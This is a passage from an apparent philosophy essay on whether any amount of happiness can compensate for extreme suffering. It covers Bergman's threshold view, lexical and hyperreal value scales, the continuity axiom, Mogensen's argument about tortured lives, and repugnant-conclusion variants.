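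The point about duration is only partly a problem for Bergman. He can say that torture is beyond compensation only if it lasts long enough, though he is unsure how long that is. But then the seventy years have little to do with the medical evidence. An attack of cluster headache lasts three hours at most, and someone could refuse Bergman's offer while thinking that happiness can compensate for any number of such attacks.

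The point about who receives the bliss raises a different doubt, because the ideal chooser will live every life and so shouldn't care which one contains the bliss. If the people answering do care, they aren't imagining themselves as the chooser. Some may be thinking about whether a sacrifice would be noble. Bergman replies that we should trust the selfish version, because people are more honest about what they would be getting when their own interests are at stake. He also says one human lifetime seems a fair starting length, though he admits he can't fully justify this.

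Tsai also suspects that few utilitarians would ask for as much happiness as Bergman supposes. Bergman compares three people's views about an hour of cluster headache. The first thinks nothing could compensate for it, the second would require an unimaginably large number of happy years, and the third would accept one happy month. Bergman says the second person has more in common with the first than with the third. Tsai suggests imagining instead a utilitarian who asks for fifty happy years. That person seems much closer to the one who asks for a month.

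### "Never" and "not for that much"

If you refuse Bergman's offer when the bliss lasts ten billion years, you would probably refuse just as firmly if it lasted for a number of years with ten billion digits. Tsai thinks this suggests that we can't tell why we refuse. Perhaps no amount of bliss would be enough, or perhaps some astronomical amount would be, but we can't feel the difference between one enormous number and another.

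Psychologists call this second failing *scope insensitivity*. Caviola and colleagues cite a well-known example in which people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Nobody concludes from this that the extra 198,000 birds are worth nothing. Ten billion years is much harder to picture than a large flock of birds, and most of us can't picture even our next forty years in any detail.

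The same failing affects our idea of the torture. A reader who accepts the offer may have imagined a few terrible minutes and labelled them "seventy years". Still, Bergman has more to prove than his opponents. They need only one amount of bliss to be enough, however large, whereas he has to rule out every amount, including those nobody can imagine. A feeling of certainty that stays the same as the numbers grow does little to support that claim.

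Refusing the offer is still reasonable evidence that compensating for the torture would take a vast amount of happiness. That would be an important result, and in most real decisions it would have the same consequences as Bergman's view, but it isn't the conclusion he wants utilitarians to draw.

### Comfort and evolution

Each side can also explain away the other's intuitions. Bergman thinks that people who write about extreme suffering usually do so in comfort, and that neither language nor memory preserves what it was like. He once spent five days very hungry on a hiking trip and tried to memorize how bad it was, because he expected to lose his sense of it after a few meals. The Korean patients' answers fit this view, since those who often wished they were dead during attacks hardly ever did between them.

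Comfortable people probably underrate agony, but correcting that mistake would show only that agony is worse than we thought, not that nothing can compensate for it. Bergman accepts this about his own example. Most people have also never felt the kind of bliss he weighs against agony, so if we underrate whatever we haven't experienced, we may be underrating both.

The opposite explanation comes from evolution. As the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* describes it, an animal usually loses more from a disaster such as a deadly injury than it gains from a success such as mating. Natural selection would therefore have made us care more about avoiding the worst than about obtaining the best, whether or not the worst matters more. This would also explain the feeling that nothing could compensate for the worst suffering,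 since animals willing to accept being eaten in exchange for some reward would leave few descendants.

Bergman gives this a little weight. Evolution also made us care more about our relatives than about strangers, and on reflection many people have decided that strangers matter just as much. He thinks we can examine our feelings about suffering in the same way, and that some of them may turn out to be right whatever their origin. That is possible, but we still wouldn't know which ones to keep, and a feeling we would have whether or not the threshold view is true is poor evidence for it.

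Evolution may, however, have made agony itself more intense than any pleasure, rather than making us exaggerate how bad agony is. People who raise the objection tend to conflate these two effects. If agony is more intense, people who judge that being burned is much worse than falling in love is good are right about the experiences humans can have. Selection also favours animals that cling to life, so it may lead people in great misery to overrate their own lives, which would weaken the evidence from survivors.

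If agony is more intense than our pleasures, it may take a very large amount of human happiness to compensate for it. But some amount might still be enough, and the best possible experiences might be better than the ones we have.

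## How a scale of value can place suffering beyond all happiness

People are often sure that some amount of happiness would compensate for a day of torture, even when they can't say how much. They picture welfare as a number line, where a pleasant walk might be +2 and the torture −1,000,000. Half a million walks then match the torture, and one more exceeds it. If the torture is a thousand times worse, matching it takes a thousand times as many walks.

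### The Archimedean assumption

The real numbers on that line have the *Archimedean property*, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number, however large. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, argues that this property leads total utilitarians to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with barely good lives is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit compared happiness to milk, since enough bottles with one drop in each can hold more than a few full bottles. In the 1980s the philosopher James Griffin noticed that such arguments assume a single scale on which enough small amounts must add up to more than a large one. Nebel thinks few people took the remark seriously because nobody had worked out a plausible alternative.

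Bergman makes the same point about suffering. He lists five commitments of total utilitarianism: the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, only welfare matters for its own sake, everyone's welfare matters equally, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum. None of these specifies what kind of quantity welfare is. To conclude that enough happiness can compensate for any suffering, a utilitarian needs a sixth assumption, for example that all welfare can be measured in real numbers on a single scale.

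A utilitarian could answer that "sum" means a sum of ordinary numbers. The sixth assumption would then be part of the theory, but it would still be an assumption about what experiences are like and would still need a defence. Nebel sees no reason to define the theory so narrowly. People can add lists of numbers as easily as single numbers, and a view on which more welfare is always better keeps the main idea of utilitarianism.

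Bergman still accepts ordinary arithmetic for comparing similar experiences. He thinks fifty people enjoying a massage is exactly 25% better than forty people enjoying one, and that the same suffering for twice as long is twice as bad. He denies only that the arithmetic must also work between very different experiences, which would mean that torture is some number of times worse than a pinprick.

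### Bergman's pairs

To prove that the five commitments do not imply compensation, Bergman describes a way of valuing worlds that satisfies them and leaves some suffering uncompensatable. He gives each world two numbers, written (S, H). S counts the catastrophic sufferings in the world, so it is zero or a positive whole number. H is a whole number for all other welfare, good and bad, so a stubbed toe lowers H and a happy year raises it. There are three rules:

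1. To combine two groups of people, add their S numbers together and their H numbers together. For example, (1, 20) and (0, 50) make (1, 70).
2. Of two worlds with different S numbers, the one with the lower S is better.
3. Of two worlds with the same S number, the one with the higher H is better.

By the second rule, (0, 10) is better than (1, 10^100). The first world has no catastrophic suffering and the second has some, so H doesn't affect the comparison. But by the third rule, (0, 11) is better than (0, 10) and (1, 11) is better than (1, 10), so happiness always has value on this scale, even in a world that contains catastrophic suffering.

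The earlier table lists the infant's agony as −31 and the good things in its life as +1. Someone who thinks no good could compensate for that agony would replace the −31 with a 1 in the S column and keep the +1.

| World | S | H |
|---|---|---|
| Woman and neighbour | 0 | 100 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, neighbour, infant and a happy sister | 1 | 161 |
| Woman, neighbour and infant | 1 | 101 |

The table lists the worlds from best to worst. The sister, whose life is worth +60, improves the world she joins, but even a trillion sisters like her would not make it better than the empty world. On ordinary numbers, the woman and her neighbour alone were enough to do that.

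This ranking is consistent. It compares every pair of worlds, has no cycles, and doesn't depend on who has which experience. Adding the same people to two worlds never changes which is better. Only the Archimedean property fails, because no number of small goods, each worth (0, 1), can make a world with one catastrophe as good as the empty world. Carlson (2007), in *Higher values and non-Archimedean additivity*, used sets of ordered pairs of real numbers to show that values can be additive even if any amount of one is better than any amount of another, which many philosophers had thought impossible. Carlson also showed that the method covers negative values.

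Wolf's ranking of populations has the same form, except that it puts every kind of ill-being first. Bergman puts only catastrophic suffering first, which makes his a threshold view.

The pairs rule out compensation partly because S can't fall below zero. Suppose a bliss were so great that it counted as −1 in the first place of the pair. One such bliss and one catastrophe would add up to (0, 0), so the suffering could be compensated, though not by any pleasure people know. Bergman mentions supreme happiness of this kind and replies that it might still rank below the worst suffering, in a place of its own. That reply is consistent, but it leaves no room for a good that could compensate for the worst suffering.

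### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

The *hyperreal numbers* give a similar result with one number for each world. They include all the real numbers and also numbers larger than every real number. If ω (omega) is one of these larger numbers and each catastrophic suffering has the value −ω, then a world with one catastrophe and ten units of happiness has the value −ω + 10. That is worse than −ω + 11 and better than −2ω + 10, and it would still be below zero with 10^100 units of happiness instead of ten.

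The more familiar infinity, ∞, would not work, because ∞ + 1 is just ∞. If torture had the value −∞, neither a second torture nor extra happiness would change the total. Nebel, following the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, adds that a small chance of something infinitely valuable would be worth as much as a large one. With hyperreals, half of ω is less than ω, so a 50% chance of catastrophe is better than a certainty of it.

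The two methods differ slightly in what they rule out. With hyperreals, no *finite* amount of happiness compensates for a catastrophe, but ω units would match it exactly. If the future could contain infinitely many happy lives, this version would leave open whether they could compensate. They could not on the natural extension of Bergman's pairs, because H never affects a comparison that S has settled.

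Neither method is new. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes half a century of work on both kinds of scale.

### The theorem about rational preferences

Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger, once objected to Bergman that rational preferences must fit a scale of real numbers. He was relying on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four conditions on preferences between gambles:

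- *Completeness*: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, you like C at least as much as A.
- *Independence*: if you like B at least as much as A, you like a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, there is some gamble between A and C that you like exactly as much as B.

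If your preferences meet all four conditions, you choose as though you had given every outcome a real number and preferred the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. If a total utilitarian adds up these same numbers, enough happiness can compensate for any suffering, because real numbers have the Archimedean property.

Bergman rejects continuity. Suppose the choice is between a world worth (0, 10) for certain and a gamble that will probably produce (0, 1,000) but might produce (1, 0). Someone who values the catastrophe at −1,000,000 on an ordinary scale should take the gamble if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a thousand. Bergman would refuse it at any chance above zero, even one in a trillion. If the chance is zero, he prefers the gamble, because 1,000 is more than 10. So there is no chance at which he would be indifferent between the two, although continuity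 requires one.

The same encyclopedia entry notes that many people would say $10 is not worth any chance of death, however small, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Stefánsson answers in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that people taking such risks does not show that refusing them is irrational. The risk may not occur to someone who has just seen the money.

Stefánsson also separates two reasons for violating continuity. Some people would not accept any risk of human extinction to give one person an extra minute of happy life, but would accept a small risk for a large enough improvement. They violate continuity without believing that nothing could compensate for extinction. Others, like Bergman, would refuse any risk however large the improvement, which Stefánsson finds too extreme.

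Someone who drops continuity can still reason about risk. According to Nakamura, the mathematician Hausner was the first to extend expected utility theory to ranked lists of utilities, in 1954. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simple derivation of such a theory. Applied to Bergman's pairs, the theory ranks gambles by their expected number of catastrophes, lowest first, and uses expected ordinary welfare to break ties. Stefánsson shows that one can also keep continuity for all outcomes short of catastrophe. In his example, only the worst of ten outcomes is catastrophic, so the usual trade-offs between chances and prizes still hold among the other nine.

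Bergman adds that nobody can exploit a person who violates continuity. Decision theorists often test a condition by asking whether people who break it would pay for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. His dean charges him $20 for each exchange until he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer. According to the book, there are compelling arguments of this sort for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. This mostly supports Bergman, though "almost" supports a weaker claim than the one he makes.

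Real numbers and continuity would not guarantee compensation anyway. Suppose a world gets n/(n + 1) points for having n happy lives, and one torture takes away 2 points. Nine happy lives are worth 0.9, 999 are worth 0.999, and no number of them is worth as much as 1, so no number of them compensates for the torture. Yet every value is a real number, and someone who maximised the average of these values would meet all four conditions. Bergman is therefore too quick to say that real-valued utility implies compensation. It does so only if the total value of happy lives can grow without limit.

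He can't use a ceiling, because he thinks fifty massages are 25% better than forty. A ceiling would also be a poor defense of the threshold view, because if each stubbed toe took away 0.01 points without limit, a hundred of them would be beyond compensation too. Nebel also objects that if value diminishes in this way, the value of helping people here could depend on how many happy people live on distant planets. Someone who wants to add welfare without a ceiling and single out extreme suffering would more naturally give up continuity.

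### How much happiness, as suffering gets worse

Even a consistent threshold can look arbitrary. Bergman tries to make his less abrupt with a *compensation schedule*, which gives the amount of happiness needed to make up for suffering of each intensity. He thinks this amount grows faster and faster, without limit, as suffering approaches the threshold where no amount of happiness can make up for it.

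In his drawings, the threshold lies at intensity 5. He leaves the exact shape of the curve open, but a simple formula with the right features sets the number of happy years needed at s/(5 − s), where s is the intensity of the suffering. As s approaches 5, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the number of years grows without limit. The last column gives a schedule that jumps suddenly at the threshold, below which suffering of intensity s needs only s happy years.

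| Intensity of suffering | Happy years needed, rising schedule | Happy years needed, sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.9 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 4.99 | 499 | 4.99 |
| 4.999999 | 4,999,999 | 4.999999 |
| 5 or more | no number is enough | no number is enough |

On the sudden schedule, five happy years are more than enough until the intensity reaches 5, and then no number is enough. On the rising schedule, the number needed climbs well before the intensity reaches 5. Bergman concludes that the radical part of his view lies below the threshold, where compensation is possible in theory but may require more happy lives than the universe could hold. If at most a million happy years were available, suffering at an intensity of 4.999999 would go uncompensated, even though enough happy years could compensate for it in theory.

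He then argues that it is a fairly small step from saying that only an unimaginably large amount of happiness could compensate for some suffering to saying that no amount could. Many utilitarians already accept that for any amount of happiness, some conceivable suffering would take more to compensate. But they could accept this because they think suffering can get worse forever, with each increase in intensity adding the same amount to the happiness needed. On that view, the amount needed has no upper limit, but it is finite at every intensity, so there is no threshold. A threshold requires the amount to become infinite at a *finite* intensity, which is the point in dispute.

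Tsai asks why anyone should expect a curve like Bergman's. The shape depends partly on how we measure suffering, and Bergman allows any measure that rises when suffering does. People can sit in water at 35°C for a long time, but a little above 40°C it quickly becomes intolerable. Tsai explains that some nerves respond to heat only above a certain temperature. Suffering seems to shoot upwards when plotted against temperature, but it might rise quite steadily when plotted against the activity of those nerves. A steep curve may therefore reflect the choice of temperature as the measure more than the amount of happiness needed to compensate for the suffering.

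The schedule also leaves one jump. In Bergman's pairs, suffering at 4.999999 lowers H by a huge amount, while suffering at 5 raises S, so the two still fall in different ranks however similar they feel. Critics of thresholds focus on this difference, and *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views* argues that even views that use lists of numbers have a problem because of it.

### Which sufferings belong in the first place

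The pairs show that the threshold view is coherent. A person can add up everyone's welfare impartially, prefer more of it to less, and still hold that no happiness compensates for some suffering, so the arithmetic of utilitarianism does not rule the view out.

But the pairs would work equally well if S counted stubbed toes. A world with one stubbed toe and 10^100 units of happiness would then be worse than an empty one, and the ranking would still be complete and free of circles. Hardly anyone would take those properties as a reason to believe the ranking. Nebel, who uses ranked lists to make some *goods* supreme, quotes John Rawls's remark that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct", although Rawls gave basic liberties that kind of priority.

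Suffering may also never reach the threshold. Bergman observes that brains and lifespans limit how much happiness is physically possible, and Tsai replies that they limit suffering too. If the worst agony a nervous system can produce lies at 4.8 on the scale, then S is zero in every world that could exist, and about 24 happy years would be enough to compensate for any suffering anyone could undergo.

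Bergman agrees that mathematics can't decide such questions. He still puts real suffering first in each pair because he believes the ideal chooser would refuse the torture, and the pairs give that belief no further support. But someone who believes in universal compensation is in a similar position, because placing torture on the same number line as a pleasant walk is also a claim about torture, and the fact that numbers add up doesn't establish it.

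## An argument that one tortured life outweighs any number of good ones

Bergman puts catastrophic suffering first because he thinks the ideal chooser would refuse the torture. Mogensen reaches a similar ranking without asking anyone to compare torture directly with bliss. In *The weight of suffering*, a 2022 working paper published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, he compares tortured lives with slightly bad ones, and slightly bad lives with good ones. If both comparisons turn out as many people expect, together they imply that no amount of happiness can outweigh the torture.

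His conclusion is that some level of lifetime welfare is so low that adding even one life at that level makes any population worse, however many good lives come with it and however good they are. Let X be any population, Y any group of people whose lives are all worth living, and T one tortured life. If ≻ means "is better than", the conclusion is:

X ≻ X + Y + T

X could be everyone now alive, or nobody. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's comments on the paper, Vinding calls the name unfortunate, because someone can rank populations this way without being a utilitarian. Mogensen thinks the view has serious drawbacks, above all that it seems to favour human extinction, and he doesn't claim that we should accept it. He wants to know what we would have to give up to reject it.

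### Five premises

Three of the premises are about how populations compare in general:

- *Completeness*: of any two populations, either the first is at least as good as the second, or the second is at least as good as the first.
- *Transitivity*: if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Separability*: X is at least as good as Y exactly when X together with some other people is at least as good as Y together with those same people.

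The other two are about bad lives. A slightly bad life is one just below zero, which is almost worth living but not quite.

- *The torture premise*: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
- *The outweighing premise*: for any group of good lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives such that adding both groups makes the population worse.

Most people who accept the torture premise do so because they cannot believe the alternative, which is a mirror image of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) gives a small example of the original. In one population, ten people have decent lives at welfare level 10, for a total of 100. In another, 101 people barely survive in poverty at level 1, for a total of 101. Total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher, and it would do the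 same if the first contained ten billion excellent lives and the second were large enough.

With a minus sign in front of each number, the second population is worse, because ten people at −10 total −100 and 101 people at −1 total −101. Mulgan points out in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) that for any world where ten billion people live in excruciating agony, total utilitarians must say there is a worse one where a vast number of people have lives almost worth living.

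Mulgan used this to block a popular defence of Parfit's conclusion, that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Wolf took this line when he set a high standard for such a life. But if we raise the zero level, the lives just below it are better too. If most affluent Westerners have lives barely worth living, as Nebel supposes, then a world with enough people living slightly worse than they do would be worse than a world with billions of people tortured all their lives.

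The torture premise is most convincing if we picture a slightly bad life as a dull one. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, noted that a life can be barely worth living because it is painless but drab, or because its ecstasies only just make its agonies worth enduring. A life can also be slightly bad in either way. Suppose ten trillion people each endure a year of torture and have almost enough joy to make up for it. It isn't obvious that ten billion lives of constant torture would be worse than that. A defender of the premise could reply that no amount of joy could come close to making up for a year of torture. But that is a claim about what happiness can compensate for within a life, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

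### From ten billion tortured lives to one

The torture premise is about *some number* of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, while the conclusion is about a single one. To close the gap, Mogensen borrows a method from Karsten Klint Jensen and Nebel. Let L be one slightly bad life, and let ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives:

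1. T ≽ 1,000 L
2. 2 T ≽ 1,000 L + T (adding one tortured life to both sides of line 1, by separability)
3. T + 1,000 L ≽ 2,000 L (adding 1,000 slightly bad lives to both sides of line 1, by separability)
4. 2 T ≽ 2,000 L (from lines 2 and 3, by transitivity)

The same steps then give 3 T ≽ 3,000 L, and so on until ten billion tortured lives are no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the torture premise, which is that ten billion tortured lives are worse than *any* number of slightly bad ones, so the supposition was false. Starting with a million slightly bad lives instead of 1,000 leads to ten quadrillion, which also contradicts the premise. By completeness, one tortured life must then be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

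This conclusion is much harder to believe than the premise it came from. Many people are sure that ten billion lives of torture would be worse than any number of dull ones. Fewer would say that one life of torture is worse than the lives of a quadrillion people who would each have been better off unborn. Nebel, who wants to avoid both repugnant conclusions, finds such claims about a single life implausibly extreme. An opponent can also reverse the proof. If a quadrillion slightly bad lives are at least as bad as one tortured life, then ten billion times as many are at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives, and the torture premise is false.

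### Adding the good lives

The rest of the proof uses only three worlds. Suppose we could add a billion people with excellent lives to the present population, but only if we also added some bad lives.

| World | Whom it contains |
|---|---|
| A | Present population |
| B | Present population, a billion excellent lives, sixty billion slightly bad lives |
| C | Present population, a billion excellent lives, one tortured life |

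By the outweighing premise, some number of slightly bad lives would make B worse than A, and we can suppose that sixty billion is enough. The first half of the proof showed that one tortured life is worse than sixty billion slightly bad ones. B and C are otherwise the same, so by separability C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is worse than A. In symbols:

1. X ≻ X + Y + 60 billion L (outweighing premise)
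2. 60 billion L ≻ T (first half of the proof)
3. X + Y + 60 billion L ≻ X + Y + T (separability)
4. X ≻ X + Y + T (transitivity)

Even a trillion excellent lives would not keep C from ranking last. B would need more slightly bad lives to be worse than A, but one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

Total utilitarians who use real numbers have to reject the torture premise. If each excellent life is worth +50 and each slightly bad life −1, World B's total is ten billion lower than A's, as the outweighing premise requires. But the tortured life would have to be worth less than −60 billion, and less than any other negative number that a larger example might need, and no real number is that low. Bergman's pairs do satisfy all five premises if S counts tortured lives and H records all other welfare, so the premises are consistent with each other, though not necessarily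 true.

### Rejecting a structural principle

Mogensen says he cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, although Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have both argued against transitivity. He finds separability nearly as compelling. Without separability, whether we should have a child could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and Parfit remarked that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

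Average utilitarianism violates separability, and Sakamoto's example shows another problem with it. If ten people are at welfare level 10, adding a hundred people at +1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. The theory therefore ranks adding one bad life above adding a hundred good ones.

Giving up separability does not even avoid the kind of result that makes Parfit's conclusion repugnant. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers average utilitarianism and related theories when our choice leaves a large population unaffected. If that population's average welfare is zero or lower, these theories can favour adding many barely good lives over excellent ones. If the average is below zero, they can favour adding enough bad lives over any given group of good lives.

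Completeness is easier to doubt. Nebel compares two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because adding a great song to *Revolver* needn't make it the better album. Similarly, some populations might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as others.

Without completeness, the first half of the proof no longer shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. But the second half still works if we replace the one tortured life with ten billion, so no number of good lives could compensate for them. Mogensen thinks this helps very little, since ten billion is small compared with the number of people who might live in the future.

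He also shows, in a footnote, that adding even one tortured life together with any number of good lives still could never make a population better or leave it equally good. At best, the new population would be incomparable to the old one. So someone who gives up completeness can deny that a world with one tortured life and a trillion blissful ones is worse than an empty world, but cannot say that it is better. Most people want to say that it is better, so they will have to reject one of the premises about bad lives.

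### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarians can deny the torture premise and accept Mulgan's conclusion. Mogensen mentions the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who say they cannot see why the conclusion is repugnant. He suggests that his argument gives everyone else a reason to accept it too, and to judge total utilitarianism less harshly.

Total utilitarians also have some support for accepting Parfit's original conclusion. Sakamoto mentions Zuber and others, who argue that avoiding it shouldn't be the main aim of population ethics. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (2019) argues that any ranking of populations that meets one of two basic conditions has a repugnant implication of this kind. According to the paper, economists have missed this because their usual definition leaves out cases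 where some people are unaffected.

This view still has the hard-to-accept implication that, if we could either save ten billion people from lifelong torture or prevent an enormous number of slightly dreary lives, preventing the dreary lives would lead to the better outcome.

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, shows what follows from accepting Mulgan's conclusion but rejecting Parfit's. Suppose someone says that a thousand excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. They will probably also say that for any number of slightly bad lives, enough barely good lives would make up for them. The thousand excellent lives would then make up for any number of slightly bad lives. On Mulgan's conclusion, for any number of tortured lives, some number of slightly bad lives would be worse. So the thousand excellent lives would also make up for any number of tortured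 lives, even 10^100. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion and treats it as a refutation. One could avoid it by denying that barely good lives can ever make up for slightly bad ones, but it's hard to see why they couldn't if each of them makes the world better.

Someone might also reject both the torture premise and Mulgan's conclusion, and say that ten billion tortured lives are neither better nor worse than a vast number of slightly bad ones. This also means giving up completeness. If the two could always be compared, ten billion tortured lives would have to be exactly as bad as some number of slightly bad lives, say a trillion. A trillion and one slightly bad lives would then be worse than the tortured lives, which this position denies. Mogensen shows that the position still implies a version of the earlier result, that a future with enough tortured lives is not better than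 an empty one, however many blissful lives it contains.

### Lives that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh

The outweighing premise has had much less attention than the two repugnant conclusions. To reject it, we have to say that some lives are so good that adding enough of them makes the world better, no matter how many slightly bad lives come with them.

People who accept Parfit's conclusion can't easily deny that enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any group of excellent ones. On their view, for any such group, some number of barely good lives would be better, and enough slightly bad lives would surely outweigh those barely good ones.

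*Lexical total utilitarianism* rejects both repugnant conclusions and the outweighing premise. Like ordinary total utilitarianism, it adds up everyone's welfare, but it describes each life with two numbers. The first is for what is deep and important in a life, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second is for more trivial goods and bads. We add and compare these pairs as we did Bergman's, except that a higher first number is now better. Here are some invented values:

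| Life | Important | Trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +5 | +20 |
| Barely worth living | 0 | +1 |
| Slightly bad | 0 | −1 |
| Tortured | −5 | −50 |

The first number for any group of barely good lives is 0, so no such group can be better than one excellent life. For the same reason, no number of slightly bad lives can be worse than one tortured life, so the torture premise holds. But one excellent life together with a million slightly bad ones comes to (5, −999,980), which is better than nobody existing. Two excellent lives and one tortured life come to (5, −10), which is also better than nobody existing, so on these numbers good lives can compensate for a tortured one.

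Bergman's pairs never allow that, but in lexical total utilitarianism the first number can go up as well as down. *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) looks for gaps in the proofs that seemed to show every theory of population must have some unacceptable result. Mogensen, citing it, says theories with two-part welfare escape many of those proofs.

Nebel thinks the simple ranking is too extreme, because the slightest advantage in what is important would outweigh any loss in what is trivial. In his own version, only a large enough advantage does so. Suppose an advantage of more than 100 in the first number outweighs any loss in the second, and each point of a smaller advantage can make up for a loss of almost ten points. One excellent life and sixty slightly bad ones add up to (5, −40), which is better than an empty world. With eighty slightly bad lives, the total is (5, −60),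 which is neither better nor worse than an empty world. But 21 excellent lives have a first number of 105, so no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. This version gives up completeness, and Nebel says he now seriously doubts that two things can be incomparable in this way.

The two-part scale also has to account for agony. If the first number recorded only autonomy and meaning, and pain affected only the second, then an infant who had neither autonomy nor meaning could be in agony without its first number falling below 0. Enough slightly bad lives would then be worse than billions of such infants, which is Mulgan's conclusion again. So agony has to lower the first number, and autonomy and meaning have to be able to raise it enough to make up for the agony. That is a substantial claim about compensation, and the arithmetic supports it no more than it supported Bergman's view.

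Rejecting the outweighing premise also doesn't show that Mogensen's conclusion is false. Someone could describe each life with *three* numbers, the first for torture, the second for what is important and the third for what is trivial. Excellent lives would then outweigh any number of slightly bad ones, but nothing would compensate for a single tortured life. Bergman describes this kind of scale in replying that supreme happiness might have its own rank below the worst suffering.

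Baker finds it hard to believe that any number of excellent lives would make a world good if it also contained 10^100 times as many slightly bad ones. He quotes a later version of Mogensen's paper, which says that this may strike us as "most repugnant of all", since each person with a slightly bad life has a life bad enough that, for their own sake, we should wish they had never been born. Vinding complains that Mogensen repeatedly calls the implications of accepting the conclusion disturbing, but never those of rejecting it. This complaint is fair for the working paper, but less so for the later version Baker quotes.

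### A world full of short-lived animals

Mogensen thinks the outweighing premise could decide whether the world today is good on balance. Most of the beings whose lives can go well or badly are animals, and very many of them are small and die young. He cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, which are small deep-sea fish. A trout may produce 20,000 young and a cod a million, and almost none survive to reproduce. If most of what such an animal feels is a painful death, its life may well be bad, though perhaps only slightly, because it is very short and the animal may be barely conscious. Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most sentient animals have lives not worth living, though he notes other researchers dispute this.

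Even a very small amount of badness in each ant's life adds up across 10 quadrillion ants. Suppose that each of eight billion people has a life worth +50, and that each ant's life is worth −0.001. The people's total is +400 billion and the ants' total is −10 trillion, so the ants outweigh the people 25 times over. If welfare is measured with ordinary numbers, whether the world is good might depend on the third decimal place of an ant's welfare. Two-part welfare avoids this. If the first part of every ant's welfare is 0, the best human lives could keep the world above zero however many ants there were, provided that they also outweighed the worst human lives.

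Farmed chickens raise the same question on a smaller scale. American farms raised nearly nine billion broilers, chickens bred for meat, in 2007. Farmers slaughter them at four to eight weeks old, when each bird has about 0.7 square feet of space. One study found that about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter and 3.3% could hardly walk. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk still judge that broilers on average have lives worth living. Many people find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen expects that if Norwood and Lusk are wrong, they are not far wrong. Norwood and Lusk are much more critical of how farms treat the breeding birds that produce the broilers. Those birds live for a year or two on about a third of the food they would choose to eat, and the economists score their lives below zero.

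All this depends on these lives being only slightly bad. Southan, who summarized Mogensen's paper, says most wild animals live too briefly for their lives to count as truly tortured. That is reasonable if we judge whole lives. But a fish that a predator swallows alive might be in agony for several minutes, and someone who thinks *episodes* of extreme suffering are beyond compensation will not be reassured by the fish's short life.

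Baker suspects that the idea appeals to people because they unfairly discount animals. Replacing the fish with human babies is one way to test this. Suppose a world contained a few thousand people with excellent lives, and trillions of babies who each lived for an hour in mild discomfort and then died. On lexical total utilitarianism, that world would be better than an empty one, however many such babies it contained. Anyone who accepts this about cod but not about babies needs to explain the difference, since the babies' lives are just as short and no worse.

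## Objections from small differences and small risks

Mogensen's conclusion and Bergman's pairs both imply that no amount of happiness can compensate for one kind of suffering. But the severity and the probability of suffering both come in degrees. Critics of the threshold view therefore look for two outcomes that are almost alike, and point out that on this view no amount of happiness could make up for the difference between them.

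### A slightly worse pain

The philosopher Elliott Thornley put a case of this kind to Bergman. Let S be the most intense suffering that happiness can still compensate for, and let G be a population happy enough to compensate for S, so that a world with S and G is better than an empty one. Let S* be the least intense suffering that no happiness can compensate for, and suppose it is only slightly worse than S. We can choose either S with G, or S* with a population *n* times as good as G.

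On the threshold view, we must choose S with G whatever *n* is, because that world is better than an empty one and the other is worse than an empty one.

Thornley then gives two versions of the improvement that make it hard to turn down. In one, an enormous number of people in G die young, and in the second world they live long lives. In the other, an enormous number suffer intensely, though below the threshold, and in the second world they don't. In that version, defenders of the threshold can't say that they are putting the relief of suffering before happiness, because they would leave all those people in great pain to stop one person's pain from getting very slightly worse.

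One reply is that, among the sufferings that happiness can compensate for, there may be no worst one, just as there is no largest number below 5. That is true of Bergman's compensation schedule, but Thornley needs only two sufferings that feel nearly the same but lie on opposite sides of the threshold. He suggests identifying them by the temperature of the fire that causes them.

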